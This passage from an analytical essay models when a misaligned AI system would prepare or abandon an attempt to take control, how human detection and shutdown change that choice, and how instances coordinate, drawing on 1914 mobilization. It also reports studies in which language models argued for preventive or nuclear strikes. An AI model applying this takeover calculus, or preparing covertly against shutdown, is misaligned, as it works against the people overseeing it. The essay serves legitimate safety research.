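A faster planner shortens only the planning. If a job needs ten days of planning and then thirty days of building, instant planning cuts the total from forty days to thirty. Russia's railways would have needed about twelve days to run 3,000 trains to the frontier even if someone had written the timetable in a second.

Mohseni (2026) emphasizes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that AI systems also depend on labour, chips and power that people supply. A system that turned against its suppliers before it could replace them would risk losing these inputs. Mohseni expects this dependence to shrink as AI systems become more capable, especially if robots take over the supply chain for computing, but treats this as an assumption. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the dependence might never end.

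Contingency plans are easier to write than to keep ready. Austria-Hungary had worked out how to send the Second Army to either front, but its twelve divisions could be at only one. Similarly, a thousand plans that need the same computers cannot all go ahead. If each plan needs its own preparations, keeping several ready uses more resources and gives other people more to notice.

Some steps also can't be reversed. Once German troops had attacked Liège, no new plan could have restored Belgium's neutrality. A planner that understood this would want to delay such steps as long as possible, but a rival could make the same calculation and act first.

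### Instances that cannot consult one another

A planner is unified only while its parts can communicate. If the network fails, or people separate the instances on purpose, each one has to act on what all the instances arranged beforehand.

Suppose two instances are organizing the workshop for forty people. They agree that at noon on Friday one will send the invitations while the other pays a deposit on the hall. At eleven the first learns that the main speaker is ill but cannot reach the second. If both go ahead, the workshop is poor and they lose 10. If both stop, they lose nothing. If only one stops, they have either reserved a hall without inviting anyone or invited people without reserving a hall, and they lose 30.

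Let *s* be the probability that the second instance has also received the news and will stop. The first instance's expected loss is then 30(1 − *s*) if it stops and 10(1 − *s*) + 30*s*, or 10 + 20*s*, if it goes ahead. Stopping is better only if *s* is above 0.4. Below that, the instance should carry out a plan that its information shows is bad. The stability price therefore arises again, even though both instances have the same goal.

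People who can't talk to each other sometimes coordinate by choosing whatever seems most obvious. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling in which players win a prize if they all guess the same number greater than zero. They tend to choose 1. Copies of one model should be good at such games, because they tend to make the same choices from the same information. In the workshop, however, they have different information, so the first instance can't use their similarity to work out what the second has heard.

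The instances could agree in advance to stop unless each receives a confirmation at half past eleven. In 1961, American bombers similarly needed a further order to cross their control line. Under such a rule, one lost message would stop a good plan. A planner that expects its instances to lose contact has to decide beforehand whether it would rather risk stopping a good plan or continuing a bad one.

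### An attempt that can be called off

Whether a system can stop a plan partway through affects whether it starts the plan. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) is a useful comparison because its model leaves out the option of stopping. The system in the model earns one unit of reward per period, and in each period people shut it down with probability *p*. A reward one period later is worth γ times as much. The system can cooperate indefinitely or take control by giving up *C* units of reward, and taking control always succeeds.

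| Choice | General value | With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)) | 50.25 |
| Take control now | γ ÷ (1 − γ) − *C* | 99 − *C* |

With these figures, the system attacks if the cost is below about 48.75. Nothing in the model changes with time, so an attack worth making next year is worth making now, and the system has no reason to prepare, watch and reconsider. The result depends heavily on the assumption that an attack is certain to succeed. If an attack worked only 60 per cent of the time and failure left the system with nothing, trying to take control would be worth 59.4 − *C*, and the system would attack only if the cost were below about 9.

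Now suppose an attempt takes preparation and succeeds with probability 0.6. Success is worth 50 to a misaligned system, failure is worth −100, and never starting is worth 0. If the system cannot stop once it begins preparing, the attempt has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so the system never starts.

Suppose instead that the system will learn before the decisive step whether the attempt will fail, and can then call everything off with a loss of 10. The expected value becomes 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10, or 26, so the system starts, even though its goals and chance of success haven't changed. Being able to stop lowers the threshold for starting from a two-thirds chance of success to one sixth.

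Imperfect warnings can also make an attempt worth starting. If a warning arrives in only a fraction *d* of the attempts that are going to fail, and never arrives by mistake, the attempt is worth −10 + 36*d*, which is positive when *d* is above about 28 per cent. Flexibility therefore makes both starting and stopping more attractive. If a flexible system and a rigid one started with the same odds, people would face fewer doomed attempts from the flexible one, but the rigid one might never have started.

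Events in 1914 partly fit this pattern. Russia mobilized before Germany, and of the two armies only Russia's could mobilize and then stand still. But Bethmann also wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, so the difference in plans only partly explains why Russia mobilized first.

Doing nothing may also be worth less than 0, as in the earlier example of preventive war. If the system expects its developers to retrain it and values that outcome at −20, even the attempt that cannot be stopped looks better. A rigid plan restrains a system only if the system can tolerate the result of doing nothing.

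### When people notice the preparations

So far the example has assumed that people do not respond to the AI system. But they have good reason to act early, because a system that keeps improving will be harder to resist later. Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to this problem. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so they should normally prefer a deal. But the weakening side may not trust the rising side to keep a deal once the balance of power has shifted. The weakening side may attack while it can, or the rising side may expect this and strike first.

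A two-period example shows why the size of the shift in power matters. In each period, people and AI systems divide one unit of resources. A war destroys 20 per cent, and the winner of a first-period war keeps the rest in both periods. Suppose people would win 90 per cent of the time now but only 10 per cent later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, to them. If they wait, the AI side could get 0.72 in the second period by fighting, so it will leave them at most 0.28. Even if it gives them everything in the first period, they get only 1.28 in total, so no deal today can match the value of fighting now.

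If the chance of winning falls only from 70 to 30 per cent, fighting now is worth 1.12 and waiting could bring up to 1.44, which leaves room for a deal. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to rise in sudden jumps, so he considers larger shifts a real danger. He adds that it makes little difference whether the AI side is one agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems, because the structure of the contest matters more than how the contestants are organised.

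Saklakov reaches a similar result. If an AI system would lose nothing by attacking, and both sides know this, people will shut the system down first, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. In reality people would have only a rough idea of the system's incentives, so they might act too late or shut down a harmless system.

A flexible planner can still be locked in by its opponent's response, because it can abandon its plan in a second but cannot make people forget what they have found. Suppose people have a chance *q* of discovering the preparations before the planner has learned whether the attempt would work. If discovery is as bad as failure, preparing is worth 26(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below about 0.21. The table adds two other responses in which people take days to act, leaving the planner time for an early attack. With a 40 per cent chance of success, that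 attack is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100, or −40.

| People's response to a discovery | What the system does | Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the system down at once | Loses 100, with no choice left | 21% |
| Shut it down after some days | Attacks early, for an average loss of 40 | 39% |
| Take some days, but limit its loss to 30 if it stops | Stops | 46% |

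In the middle case, the system launches an attack it would never have chosen freely, because the alternative has become worse. Joffre and Moltke described their own position in similar terms. Milder treatment prevents the desperate attack but makes preparing more tempting. A fast response works better against both the attack and the preparation, if people can tell a real threat from a false alarm.

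In Mohseni's model, people halt the development of more capable AI when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even if continuing could have benefited both sides. A binding promise about that bargain would prevent this loss, but a unified planner would have trouble making one because it can rewrite its promises in minutes, like any other part of its plan. Mohseni therefore recommends building devices that bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt development.

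Both sides would also need an obvious place to stop. The "Halt in Belgrade" had one, since everyone could see whether the Austrian army had gone past the Serbian capital. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so a conflict with them would have fewer obvious stopping places.

These pressures apply when neither side can ignore the other. Goldstein leaves out AI systems vastly more powerful than people, because they would hardly need to account for human resistance. Detection would matter little for such a system, and the main limits on its flexibility would be physical.

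### Whether a model could have its own cult of the offensive

A unified planner could also be too ready to strike first because it overestimated the advantage of doing so. Language models learn from human writing, including the works of generals like Foch and decades of Cold War strategy. Some of that writing is about AI, such as Saklakov's conclusion that a far-sighted misaligned system should attack early. Histories may also give more space to spectacular surprise attacks than to wars that cautious leaders avoided. A model could absorb a belief in the offensive from such material, and every copy would share it.

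Shared goals could make a first strike more tempting even to a planner with no false beliefs about the odds, because it would have less to fear from war. Shulman, in a passage Hanson quotes, imagines a surprise attack that would destroy a rival but provoke retaliation that would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. People would call that a disaster, but a group of copies that routinely deletes and replaces its members might not. In the earlier example of two states that must strike or wait, halving the losses from war would lower the threshold for striking from 0.8 to 0.6 when the advantage in moving first is small.

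Researchers have seen models argue for striking first since at least 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) quotes GPT-3.5, playing a fictional country, ordering a full nuclear attack on a neighbour that had just acquired nuclear weapons. The model's stated aim was to remove the threat and dominate the region. This is the logic of preventive war, though GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

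Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. None of them chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained without a deadline, with a median peak of 175 on a 1,000-point escalation scale, but with a deadline its median peak was 900, above the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack.

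These results resemble July 1914, but Payne's design partly explains them. Some prompts included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other scenario details. Escalation also helped models win, so learning to attack would have been correct in this simulation. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. The models did not always escalate. In one game, Claude identified the possibility that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

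The language a model reasons in can also change its choice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In the scenario where the country was already winning, he gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese.

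The facts were the same in both languages, so the difference must have come from something Claude learned from text. That was not necessarily a belief about whether attacking works. Touchent designed the game so that a launch always guaranteed victory, and Claude often mentioned the moral cost when it reasoned in Japanese, so it may have agreed that the attack would succeed and objected to it anyway. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

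A tendency also has to be stable before it can count as a belief. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. But when the researchers asked a model the same question five times with the options reordered, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Because the scenarios have no correct answers, we can't tell from the results whether this reflects a stereotype or a sensible view of a weak state's position.

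To show that a model's belief in the advantage of moving first is unfounded, researchers need to know the real advantage. They could set it themselves in a simulated conflict, then ask the model to estimate it before choosing whether to attack. If the advantage was small, the model should lower a high estimate after watching defenders win repeatedly. A model that kept its high estimate would be making the error that Van Evera attributes to the generals of 1914. If the model's estimate was accurate but it attacked anyway, the cause would be its goals or its reasoning.

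The researchers could then present the same numbers as a price war between two shops. If a model overestimated the advantage of moving first only when the story involved armies, it probably learned the error from texts about war. The result would also have to hold across repeated runs, reordered options and a change of language or country. Because a model advising an imaginary government might reason differently about its own conflict with its developers, the test would also need a version in which the two sides were an AI system and the people who could switch it off.
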